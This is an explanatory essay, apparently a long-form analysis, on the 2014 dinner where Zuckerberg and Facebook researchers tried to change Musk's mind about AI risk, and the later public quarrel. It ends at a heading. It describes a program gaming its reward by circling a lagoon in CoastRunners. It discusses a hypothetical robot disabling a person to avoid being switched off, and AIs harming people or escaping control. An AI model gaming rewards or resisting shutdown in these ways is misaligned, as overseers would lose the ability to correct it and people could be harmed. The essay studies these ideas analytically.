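# The 2014 Dinner at Which Mark Zuckerberg Tried to Change Elon Musk's Mind About AI Risk

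## What happened at the dinner, and how do we know?

On 19 November 2014, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hosted Elon Musk for dinner at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto, California. Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and for some months he had been warning the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Zuckerberg thought he was being alarmist. Two researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other Facebook executives also came, and the Facebook side tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but failed. Yann LeCun, the head of the lab, later recalled Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

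The dinner stayed private for three and a half years, until Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, made it public in June 2018. By then, Zuckerberg and Musk had begun to criticise each other's views on AI openly. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) is a long article about a wider split in Silicon Valley. It opens with the dinner and describes it in a few short paragraphs.

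Musk feared superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outthinks humans in general. None existed in 2014, when the AI systems in use were all narrow, each doing one kind of job, such as recognising faces or filtering email. In Metz's summary, Musk worried that machines smarter than people could turn against them, and Metz refers his readers to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Musk's own example, given at a Vanity Fair conference and reported by Business Insider in *ELON MUSK*, was a program built only to get rid of spam, which concluded that the best way to do so was to get rid of humans. Its goal is misspecified, meaning that a machine can meet it in ways its designers did not want. Such a program could be dangerous without hating anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies such risks, made the same point the day before the dinner. Its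 *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) describes the worry that taking over the world would help a superhuman machine with almost any goal, even one as harmless as calculating digits of pi.

The "killer robots" of Metz's headline are machines of this sort, and the disagreement he describes between Musk and Zuckerberg is about superintelligence. Reporters and campaigners also use the phrase for autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. Musk was one of 116 signatories of a letter asking the United Nations for strict oversight of these weapons, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (2017). Metz's article also touches on military AI, in a passage about Google employees who protested against a Pentagon contract.

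### The hosts and their new lab

LeCun was known for his work on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. According to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yann LeCun*, he worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, became head of image-processing research at AT&T in 1996 and joined New York University as a professor in 2003. Zuckerberg and Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief, recruited him in 2013 to found the company's AI lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). Schroepfer told Fortune (2020) that the company had been reluctant because it had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product. LeCun set up the lab with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence.

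The people trying to reassure Musk took the idea of human-like machines seriously and were hiring people to build them.

They were also late to an expensive competition for AI researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their services, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the end of that year both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had started in 2010 to build a machine able to do anything the brain can do. The founders insisted that no buyer put their technology to military use, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general intelligence they produced.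 Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept the conditions, and DeepMind went to Google for $650 million. Zuckerberg had therefore already rejected a proposal for special safeguards around advanced AI before his dinner with Musk. The article does not give his reasons, and he could have had commercial ones unrelated to how dangerous he thought the technology was.

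### How Musk came to worry

Musk's concern about AI went back to a conversation with Hassabis. *The control key*, a 2023 article in TIME magazine, puts their first meeting at a conference in 2012, after which Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that he wanted to reach Mars partly so that human consciousness would survive a war, an asteroid strike or a general collapse on Earth. Hassabis added another threat, that a machine could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Metz and colleagues give much the same account, but in theirs Hassabis says more pointedly that the Mars plan would work so long as the machines did not follow the colonists there.

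Musk repeatedly raised the subject in private with Larry Page, then the head of Google and a friend he often stayed with, but Page was dismissive. At the end of 2013 Musk was dismayed to hear that Page planned to buy DeepMind. So Zuckerberg was not the first technology chief to tell Musk that his worries were unfounded, and if TIME has the chronology right, Musk had already been arguing about AI risk for two years.

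Musk's public warnings about AI had begun by June 2014, when CNBC reported on them. On Twitter on 2 August, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that by developing it "we are summoning the demon", as SlashGear recounted in *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. An existential risk, in the sense Musk had adopted, is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation.

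### The deleted comment

Neither of those remarks included a date. Musk did include one in a comment that was not meant for the public. On 14 November, five days before the dinner, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) named Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the respected people who had recently become alarmed, and argued that talk of machines taking over adds a layer of religious thinking to what should be a technical field. John Brockman, the founder of Edge, invited comments of up to 500 words, and Musk's appeared briefly below the talk.

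Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding narrow AI, was "growing at a pace close to exponential", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He wrote that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. He added that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet, but that this "remains to be seen".

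The comment disappeared, within minutes according to Business Insider, but a Reddit user called "Buck-Nasty" had a screenshot, and the press picked it up. Some readers took it for a hoax. In the discussion under *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on a forum where people debated AI risk, one participant guessed that a crank had written to Edge in Musk's name. IBTimes reported in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* that Musk's spokespeople confirmed he wrote the comment but said he had meant it as an email to Brockman, not for publication. The mistake is easy to understand, since Brockman had just asked his circle for comments on the topic. Musk is not among the eighteen commenters listed on Edge's page.

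The surviving copies differ in places, but the forecast is identical in all of them. SlashGear prints a slightly longer text, in which Musk refers to "artificial general intelligence" where other copies have "artificial intelligence", calls himself "normally super pro technology", and says he had never raised the issue until recent months. If the spokespeople's explanation is right, the text is also some evidence that Musk meant what he said in public, because he was making the same claim, in stronger terms, to a single reader.

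Musk's forecast was very short, even among people who shared his concern. MIRI cited a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, an even chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. MIRI's writer and Bostrom both put more of the probability in later years. They wanted safety work to start early because they expected the problem to take decades to solve. The comparison is not exact, since "something seriously dangerous" is a looser phrase than "human-level AI". *Musk on AGI Timeframes* noted that it could mean anything from a bad version of the 2010 stock-market flash crash to the end of the world.

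The comment may have prompted the invitation, given the timing, but Metz does not mention it. He traces Zuckerberg's irritation to what Musk had been saying in television interviews and on social media.

### How far to trust the account

LeCun is the only witness Metz names, and he was hardly neutral. He worked for Zuckerberg in 2014, was still at Facebook when the article appeared, and had taken one side in the argument. But the remark he passed on doesn't make Musk look bad. It shows Musk keeping to his position when outnumbered five to one, and it matches what he was telling everyone else that autumn. LeCun may not have remembered the exact words after three and a half years, but there is little reason to doubt that he got the gist right.

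Metz attributes only that one remark to LeCun. He gives no source for the date, the number of guests or the statement that Musk would not change his mind. LeCun may have supplied all of these details, or some may have come from a guest who preferred to stay anonymous. The exact date, 19 November, suggests that somebody checked a calendar or an old email, though that is a guess.

Metz writes that neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would talk in detail about the dinner or their long-running debate, which at least implies that he asked them. In Gradient Dissent's 2021 interview *Cade Metz — The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, recorded when he had just written a book on the field, Metz said he usually gets a story from one person, takes it to another who has been harder to reach, and keeps going back, sometimes for years. If he did the same here, both men had a chance to object before publication. Musk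 had already confirmed part of the story in July 2017, when he wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject, though he did not mention where or when.

Accounts of another private gathering show how details can change in retelling. TIME and The New York Times both describe a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, in which Page accused Musk of favouring his own species over digital minds. *The control key* places the party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it in July 2015. Either one account has the year wrong or the two men had the same argument on two occasions. There is no similar conflict over the date of the Palo Alto dinner, but it would be a mistake to rely heavily on details that come from only one source.

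The guest list is the weakest part of the account. Six people were at the table, including Musk and Zuckerberg. Of the other four, two researchers and two executives, Metz names only LeCun, who was presumably one of the researchers. Schroepfer is an obvious candidate for one of the executives, since he was the company's technology chief and had helped recruit LeCun the year before. But Metz's article does not place him there, and without a second source his presence remains unconfirmed.

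Metz's article gives almost as little detail about Zuckerberg's motive, reporting only that he thought Musk was behaving like an alarmist. That may have been reason enough, since Zuckerberg believed Musk was mistaken and employed a scientist well placed to tell him why. He may also have had more practical reasons, though Metz mentions none. Facebook had just started a lab and was competing for a small number of researchers, and a famous engineer who kept comparing their work to nuclear weapons could make hiring harder or attract the attention of governments.

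Metz quotes only Musk from the evening and reports none of the arguments that LeCun and Zuckerberg made to Musk, so their case has to come from what they said elsewhere.

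## What did each side argue, and how good were the arguments?

Only one sentence of the dinner conversation is on record, but all three men spoke or wrote about AI risk elsewhere. Musk commented on it often in the weeks before the dinner. Zuckerberg's fullest statements date from early 2016, and LeCun's run from the spring of 2014 to 2017, with a long debate in 2019. Any of them may have sharpened his views over that time, possibly because of the dinner.

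### Musk's argument

Musk never set his argument out formally, but his remarks from October and November 2014 fit together as a chain:

1. Machines may come to outthink people. At the Vanity Fair conference on 8 October, Musk described a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement", as Fortune (2014) reported. Such a program would improve its own design, use the gain to improve itself further, and perhaps soon leave its designers behind.
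2. The machines may then act against us. Musk's condition was that the machine's "utility function" be detrimental to humanity. A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the machine picks whatever action it expects to score best. The rule need not mention harm at all, as in his example of the spam filter.
3. Progress is faster than outsiders see. Musk told the same audience that he didn't think anyone realised how quickly AI was advancing, and his deleted Edge comment in November put a date on the danger.
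4. So precautions have to come first. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later in October, he said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) preserves the wording.

Musk's conclusion was milder than the language around it, since he was not asking anyone to stop. But at MIT he went straight on to compare AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. A demon, unlike a utility function, has a will of its own. Musk did not clearly choose between these two ideas of the risk until August 2016, in a Werner Herzog documentary clip that Fortune (2016) published. He said the biggest risk was not that AI would develop its own will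 but that it would follow the will of whoever set its utility function, which could turn out badly "even if its intent is benign". At the dinner, LeCun and Zuckerberg could reasonably have thought they were arguing against the idea of an AI with its own will.

### Facebook's argument

In May 2014, before the dinner, LeCun wrote on Reddit that machines able to pose an existential risk were still "very, very far" away, which left time to work out how to deal with them. He expected AI to arrive gradually. But he also called the risk a problem "we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In January 2015, two months after the dinner, he said that Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015).

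LeCun's tone had hardened by February 2016, when he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and, if it could happen at all, decades away. He argued that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016), by a former executive director of MIRI, reprints the full post and responds to it.

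LeCun added a reason in July 2016, during a question-and-answer session on Quora, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He argued that people have only met intelligence in other people, so they assume it comes with human drives. He said that "the will to dominate is a very human one", and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in. He thought "we would have to be very stupid to let" a catastrophe happen, but he did not call one impossible.

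Zuckerberg talked more about what AI was for. In 2015 he described Facebook's aim as systems "better than humans at our primary senses", such as vision and hearing, in remarks that Entrepreneur quoted. Such systems are narrow AI, and much of his optimism concerned machines that Musk was not worried about. On 3 January 2016, he announced in a post that he would build a simple AI to run his house. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper* (Smith, 2016) quotes his reply to a comment on the post, in which he said the idea of AI as a huge danger "seems far-fetched to me" and much less likely than disasters from widespread disease or violence. He answered "I'll be careful" when a follower asked him not to accidentally create Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films.

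Zuckerberg gave his fullest answer to Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, in an interview that Die Welt am Sonntag printed on 28 February 2016. (The date comes from CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg ‘very concerned’ about ISIS threats* (2016).) He said that by default "all the machines that we build serve humans", and that this should stay true "unless we really mess something up". He also compared the AI debate to worrying in the 1800s that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, he said, and if they had put safety first, nobody would ever have built one.

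Many retellings add that Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical". He certainly used the word "far-fetched", but the evidence that he chose "hysterical" is thin. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports, without quoting him, that he put Musk's reaction "a little more on the hysterical side". Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI*, which cites Business Insider, later prints the word as a quotation from Zuckerberg. Business Insider's odd phrasing suggests that Döpfner may have offered him the word in a question, but that is a guess.

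The Fox Business article, supplied by the investment site Motley Fool, also pointed out that Facebook relied on AI for its news feed, spam filters and planned chatbots, while Musk's companies depended on it much less. Facebook also had good reason to avoid regulation. These interests may help explain why each man found his own view appealing, but they have no bearing on who was right.

### Building first and making safe later

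The comparison with aircraft works for technologies whose accidents humanity survives. A plane crash kills the people on board, but investigators study the wreck and later designers learn from what they find. If the first superintelligence to escape control disabled everyone who could correct it, nobody could use the lesson to build a safer one. A closer parallel may be the wartime atomic bomb project, whose physicists worked out whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they set one off.

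This reply assumes that the first serious failure would also be the last. If progress were gradual, as LeCun expected, weaker systems would fail first and in smaller ways, and people would learn from those failures much as they learned from early aircraft. Musk's idea of recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect faster change with less room for error, but in 2014 nobody had built a program that worked this way. The disagreement therefore depends on how much warning people would get, and neither side had much evidence about that. Zuckerberg also overstated his case when he said that nobody who put safety first would have built a plane. Making an aircraft safer is part of building it, and Musk had asked for oversight, not a halt.

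The comparison with disease and violence has a different weakness, because Zuckerberg compared only how likely the disasters were, not how bad they would be. Even a terrible epidemic leaves survivors who can rebuild, but an existential catastrophe does not, so it could deserve attention at a much lower probability. This reasoning can be abused, because a large enough imagined disaster makes even a tiny probability look urgent. Musk therefore needed some grounds for thinking the probability was more than negligible. Neither he nor Zuckerberg offered a number.

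### Do machines serve people by default?

Zuckerberg's claim about the default was easier to test, because machines with goals already existed. One test came in 2016, when researchers at OpenAI, the lab Musk had helped found the year before, trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But OpenAI explains that players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a program that scored high would also finish the race.

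The program learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and shifting towards those that had earned more points. It found a secluded lagoon where targets reappeared after being hit, and circled there, hitting the same ones repeatedly. The boat crashed, caught fire and travelled in the wrong direction, yet scored about 20% more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). Metz, who uses the example in his article on the feud, says it also rammed other boats.

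The program had worked correctly. The reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy, the way of playing that earns the most points (DeepMind, 2020). A race ends, but a boat can keep circling the lagoon and collecting points for as long as the game runs. Designers can prevent this by making the extra reward "potential-based". In the simplest version, they assign every position on the course a value, Φ, and reward each move with Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Around any closed loop these rewards add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. But designers have to realise they need this fix, and OpenAI's researchers found out only by watching the boat.

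The boat example is fairly good evidence against Zuckerberg's default assumption. The program pursued a score that didn't match what its makers wanted, although they were experts and the task was simple. His exception, that we might "really mess something up", therefore covers quite an ordinary mistake. The example is weaker evidence for Musk. The boat was in a video game, the fault was visible to anyone who looked, and the program did nothing to stop people from correcting it, whereas Musk feared a machine that would resist.

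### Would a machine protect itself?

LeCun meant his argument about the will to dominate to rule out that resistance. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made the same argument in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), published within a month of the dinner. Etzioni wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will form goals and a will of its own. LeCun later gave the argument an evolutionary basis in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another.

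This is a convincing reply to the films, but not to Bostrom or Muehlhauser, because neither was afraid of malice. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that he knew of nobody who was. They worried, as MIRI had written the day before the dinner, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power, and so to stay switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the point to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* by leaving the person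 alone and 1 by pressing the button. Pressing is better however small *p* is, so the robot would do it even without hatred or a survival instinct.

Zador objected that Russell had built the answer into the example, because attacking people in the real world is risky, since they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the robot presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. LeCun proposed making that penalty large on purpose. Designers would put safeguards into the machine's objective and add new ones when something unforeseen went wrong. He wrote that building cars without brakes would lead to deaths, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out.

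Both replies are sound as far as they go, and they shift the argument to a better question, which is whether designers can think of every safeguard in time. Russell doubted that they could, for a reason Muehlhauser had already quoted against LeCun in 2016. If a machine's objective mentions only some features of the world, a machine that optimizes hard for it will often drive the other features to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. Each safeguard adds one more feature to the objective but leaves the rest unprotected.

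To show that people can correct an objective, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that the example supported his own argument, because the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, a mistake LeCun had said only extremely stupid people would make. I think the example supports both of them. Facebook did get the objective wrong, but it was also able to change the objective, because a news feed cannot prevent its owner from doing so.

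In February 2016, LeCun half-jokingly proposed a last line of defence, and he repeated the idea later that year and in 2019. If a general AI went wrong, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win if the two had equal computing power. That is a large assumption, because the general AI may have been gathering resources for some time. Someone would also need to have the narrow AI ready. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who was informally moderating the 2019 exchange, understood Russell to be worried that the defending AIs would be armed and could themselves have misspecified goals.

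Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador were perhaps content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to risk everyone's lives on the remaining 0.1%. Bengio also pointed out that one careless or greedy developer may be enough to cause a disaster even if most are careful, which LeCun's argument about stupidity doesn't address. Musk and LeCun were closer on this than they sounded. Musk wanted oversight in 2014 so that nobody would do something "very foolish", and LeCun said in 2016 that disaster would require people to be "very stupid". They disagreed about how often clever people make such mistakes when they have money at stake.

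### How near was the danger?

LeCun's argument about timing was stronger than Musk's, which forecast five to ten years. Even if a machine could outthink people, it might not happen soon. When LeCun wrote in 2016 that any danger was decades off, Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along. In April 2017, LeCun still thought human-level machines were decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

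Musk argued from the speed of progress that the danger was near and not merely possible, but his evidence for that speed was mostly private. Besides investing in DeepMind, he had put money into an AI start-up called Vicarious to keep an eye on the field. When Popular Science asked Vicarious in January 2015 what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, the company said, in effect, that it was doing nothing. This weakens Musk's claim that the leading companies recognised the danger, although DeepMind's founders had plainly thought about it when they demanded an oversight board.

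LeCun also distrusted the word "exponential". In an interview in early 2015, he repeated a remark by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential one. Progress that seems to be taking off may be about to hit a limit. But nobody can tell from the early part of the curve how far away the limit is, and LeCun himself misjudged the pace of progress. Metz reports that in January 2016, two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a professional at the board game Go, LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo supported Musk's more modest claim that work inside a few labs was running ahead of what others could see, but it was narrow AI, so it did not support the date he gave.

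Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, made a more basic objection in March 2018, at an Amazon conference in Palm Springs. He was debating Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster who argued that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him, and implied that nobody could prove such a claim right or wrong. Brooks was right about the claim as a whole, since nobody can test it before superintelligence exists, but the same is true of Zuckerberg's assurance that people will work out safety along the way. Parts of the argument can still be tested. OpenAI's boat experiment tested whether a reasonable-looking goal can go wrong, and Musk's forecast could be checked because it gave a date.

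Etzioni, who was in the audience, then went on stage and attacked Harris for three minutes. He said AI systems at the time were so limited that spending so much time on superintelligence made no sense. He also said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry was "very much a fringe argument".

This was partly true as a description of opinion. MIT Technology Review had likewise found that the direst warnings sounded overblown to many of the people developing the technology. But Russell had co-written a standard AI textbook, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Metz that researchers were building very powerful systems whose impact they could not understand. The possibility of superintelligence was not a fringe idea either. At a private meeting of leading researchers in Asilomar, California,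 in January 2017, one panellist after another said that it was possible, until Musk said "No" and got a laugh. Etzioni's charge also soon became less accurate. By 2023 Bengio and Hinton were both warning of catastrophe, as Digital Trends reported, though LeCun was not.

Demis Hassabis, whose lab had built AlphaGo, told Metz in 2018 that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme. At a symposium that LeCun organised in New York in January 2016, Hassabis had hoped for major progress towards human-level AI within decades. Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, records that another speaker there, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, warned against two opposite mistakes: thinking that human-level AI was a couple of years away, and thinking it was too remote to need much thought. Hassabis avoided both mistakes, telling Metz that the threat had not arrived but that researchers should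 "use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare". He accepted something like LeCun's timescale but agreed with Musk that precautions should come early. This position was also convenient for the head of a lab trying to build general AI, since it let the research continue while researchers prepared.

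## How did the disagreement become a public quarrel?

Zuckerberg had publicly dismissed fears of AI early in 2016, but his next friction with Musk was over a rocket explosion. On 1 September 2016, a SpaceX Falcon 9 blew up on its launch pad in Florida during a routine test. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed Amos 6, a $200 million satellite that Facebook planned to use to bring internet access to remote villages in Africa, the Middle East and Europe. Zuckerberg, who was travelling in Africa, wrote that he was "deeply disappointed to hear that SpaceX's launch failure destroyed our satellite". The satellite in fact belonged to an Israeli company, Spacecom, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg 'deeply disappointed' SpaceX explosion blew up $200m Facebook satellite* (2016). Time wrote that the statement read like a jab at Musk. The grievance was unrelated to AI, but Bloomberg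 mentioned it when the two men fell out in July 2017, in a report that TechCentral republished.

By March 2017, Zuckerberg had built the AI home assistant he had announced the year before, and named it Jarvis. That month, Musk dismissed it in a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd: "It's really not AI to turn the lights on, set the temperature." Quartz's *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can’t agree on what AI is* explains what he probably meant. Jarvis used one program to transcribe Zuckerberg's voice, another to work out the request, and a separate piece of code to switch on the light, so no single system understood the whole task. Templeton, in *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Jarvis A.I. Isn't A.I*, objected that Jarvis learned from its owners' wishes, which made it AI by a definition Musk himself had used until then.

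Templeton was right about the word, since parts of Jarvis were neural networks. But the remark suggests that Musk barely counted this kind of narrow AI as AI, which helps explain why the two men kept misunderstanding each other.

### Ten days in July

On Saturday 15 July 2017, Musk took questions at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* mistakenly puts the event in June. Morris (2017) reported it on the afternoon of 15 July in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, and a Reuters photograph in Fortune (2017) carries the July date.

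AI took up only a small part of the hour. According to the Associated Press, Musk first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. He then called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for regulation before anything went wrong. He said governments could react to car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food afterwards because these had never threatened civilisation as a whole, but he thought that with AI it would be too late by then.

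Musk also argued that governments should act instead of trusting companies to be careful. If one company paused, he said, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster, so regulators had to tell every team to "just pause and make sure this is safe". He added that he was against overregulation.

His main example was a program that might start a war by spreading fake news and spoofing email accounts, to push up the value of defence companies. He had used a similar example in Herzog's documentary, where an investor tells an AI only to maximise a portfolio. The goal is misspecified because the investor wants profit but has not mentioned peace. This was a fairly careful illustration of his fear, but he also told the governors that people would not know how to react "until people see robots going down the street killing people". Quillette (2017) later complained, reasonably, that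 lazy journalists had reduced the subject to the Terminator films. It also said that serious thinkers such as Musk never talked about cartoonish killer robots, although Musk had given the governors that image himself.

Zuckerberg responded eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, while smoking meat in his Palo Alto backyard and answering questions on a live Facebook video. A viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had named AI as his largest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. According to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* (2017), Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" about AI and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this very negative and added, "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible".

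Zuckerberg did not name Musk, but the viewer had, and so did the headlines. Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user linked to a report of the video and commented that Zuckerberg "blasts" Musk's warnings. Musk replied, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He may have been thinking of the dinner, but he did not say so, and the two men could have discussed AI on other occasions.

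Another user told Musk he should set out strong arguments in a well-written blog post to win over sceptics. Musk replied, "Movie on the subject coming soon" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*).

That evening, Zuckerberg congratulated Facebook's researchers in a post on a prize-winning paper at a computer-vision conference. He did not mention the tweet. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, suspected that Zuckerberg mentioned the prize to show that his understanding was not as limited as Musk had claimed. Vanian may well have been right, but a chief executive might have praised the award even without the quarrel.

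Musk's tweet contained no argument, while Zuckerberg had at least given a reason for using the word "irresponsible." Zuckerberg's understanding of AI may have been limited, but LeCun's was not, and LeCun agreed with him.

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Zuckerberg argued that delaying AI would harm people. He said in the video that AI was already helping doctors diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and that car accidents were still one of the top causes of death. "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars," he said, and against better diagnosis for the sick. He could not see how some people did this in good conscience. He accepted that developers need to be careful about what they build and how people will use it, but found calls to slow the work down "really questionable".

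The harm he described is real, and people who recommend caution can easily forget it. But both of his examples are narrow AI, and Musk's warnings were about general AI, as Fortune (2018) pointed out in a later dispute. A government could limit attempts to build superintelligence without delaying a program that finds tumours. Musk wasn't against safer cars either, and was trying to sell them himself. He later used the same argument when, Metz reports, he scolded journalists on a 2018 Tesla earnings call for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent.

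Zuckerberg's post on Tuesday evening suggests a better version of his argument. He wrote that "improvements in basic research improve systems across so many different fields", from medicine and cars to search results. If so, narrow and general AI are easier to separate as products than as research, and a pause in basic research would delay the useful products too. Musk had asked for a pause by "all the teams in the game" without saying which work it should cover. A broad pause would have done much of the harm Zuckerberg feared, while a rule confined to the most general systems would have done less.

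A pause in AI development might be justified even if it led to many deaths. Suppose AI could save a million lives a year, and a pause would delay this by one year. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. Counting only them, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 7,500. Musk presumably thought the danger was much greater than that. But the pause would also have to reduce the danger, and a year of waiting achieves little if nobody knows what to do with the time.

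### Was it too early for rules?

LeCun pressed this point that week in a Facebook comment, which City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are embroiled in a geeky spat* (2017) reprinted. He wrote that almost everyone he knew thought it "either crazy or hugely premature" to call for regulation because superintelligent AI might soon take over the world. He compared it to asking for the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator, in 1870, when people knew that heavier-than-air flight was possible in principle but nobody knew how to achieve controllable flight, which was still three decades away.

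This is a good argument against detailed safety rules, since an inspector in 1870 would have had no aircraft to inspect and no idea what made one safe. It is weaker against lighter oversight, such as requiring companies to tell a government what they are building. The comparison also has the same flaw as Zuckerberg's earlier one with planes, since people might not survive the first AI disaster. And LeCun did not explain how anyone would know when regulation was no longer premature.

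LeCun was more conciliatory than the two chief executives. He said people in the field agreed on a surprising amount and mostly disagreed about "rather philosophical issues that have no short-term relevance". He wrote that nobody denied that AI raised questions of safety and ethics. He and others had created the Partnership on AI, which their employers were funding, to discuss those questions.

Other specialists also thought Musk was early, but they drew different conclusions about regulation. Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, collected several of their replies a few days before Zuckerberg's video. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. He was confident that safety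 researchers would have worked out the safeguards by then. Etzioni did not want a new regulator. "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming," he wrote. He did support research on "AI guardians", systems that would check whether other AI systems obey human laws and values.

Martin Ford, who had written a book on robots and unemployment, called Musk's fears legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early. He also warned that regulation could make the United States fall behind China. Musk's own reasoning supports this objection, because if competition prevents one company from pausing alone, it may also prevent one country from doing so. The governors in Providence had authority only over their states. Musk's argument calls for an agreement between national governments, a possibility he had raised at MIT in 2014.

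### Problems closer to hand

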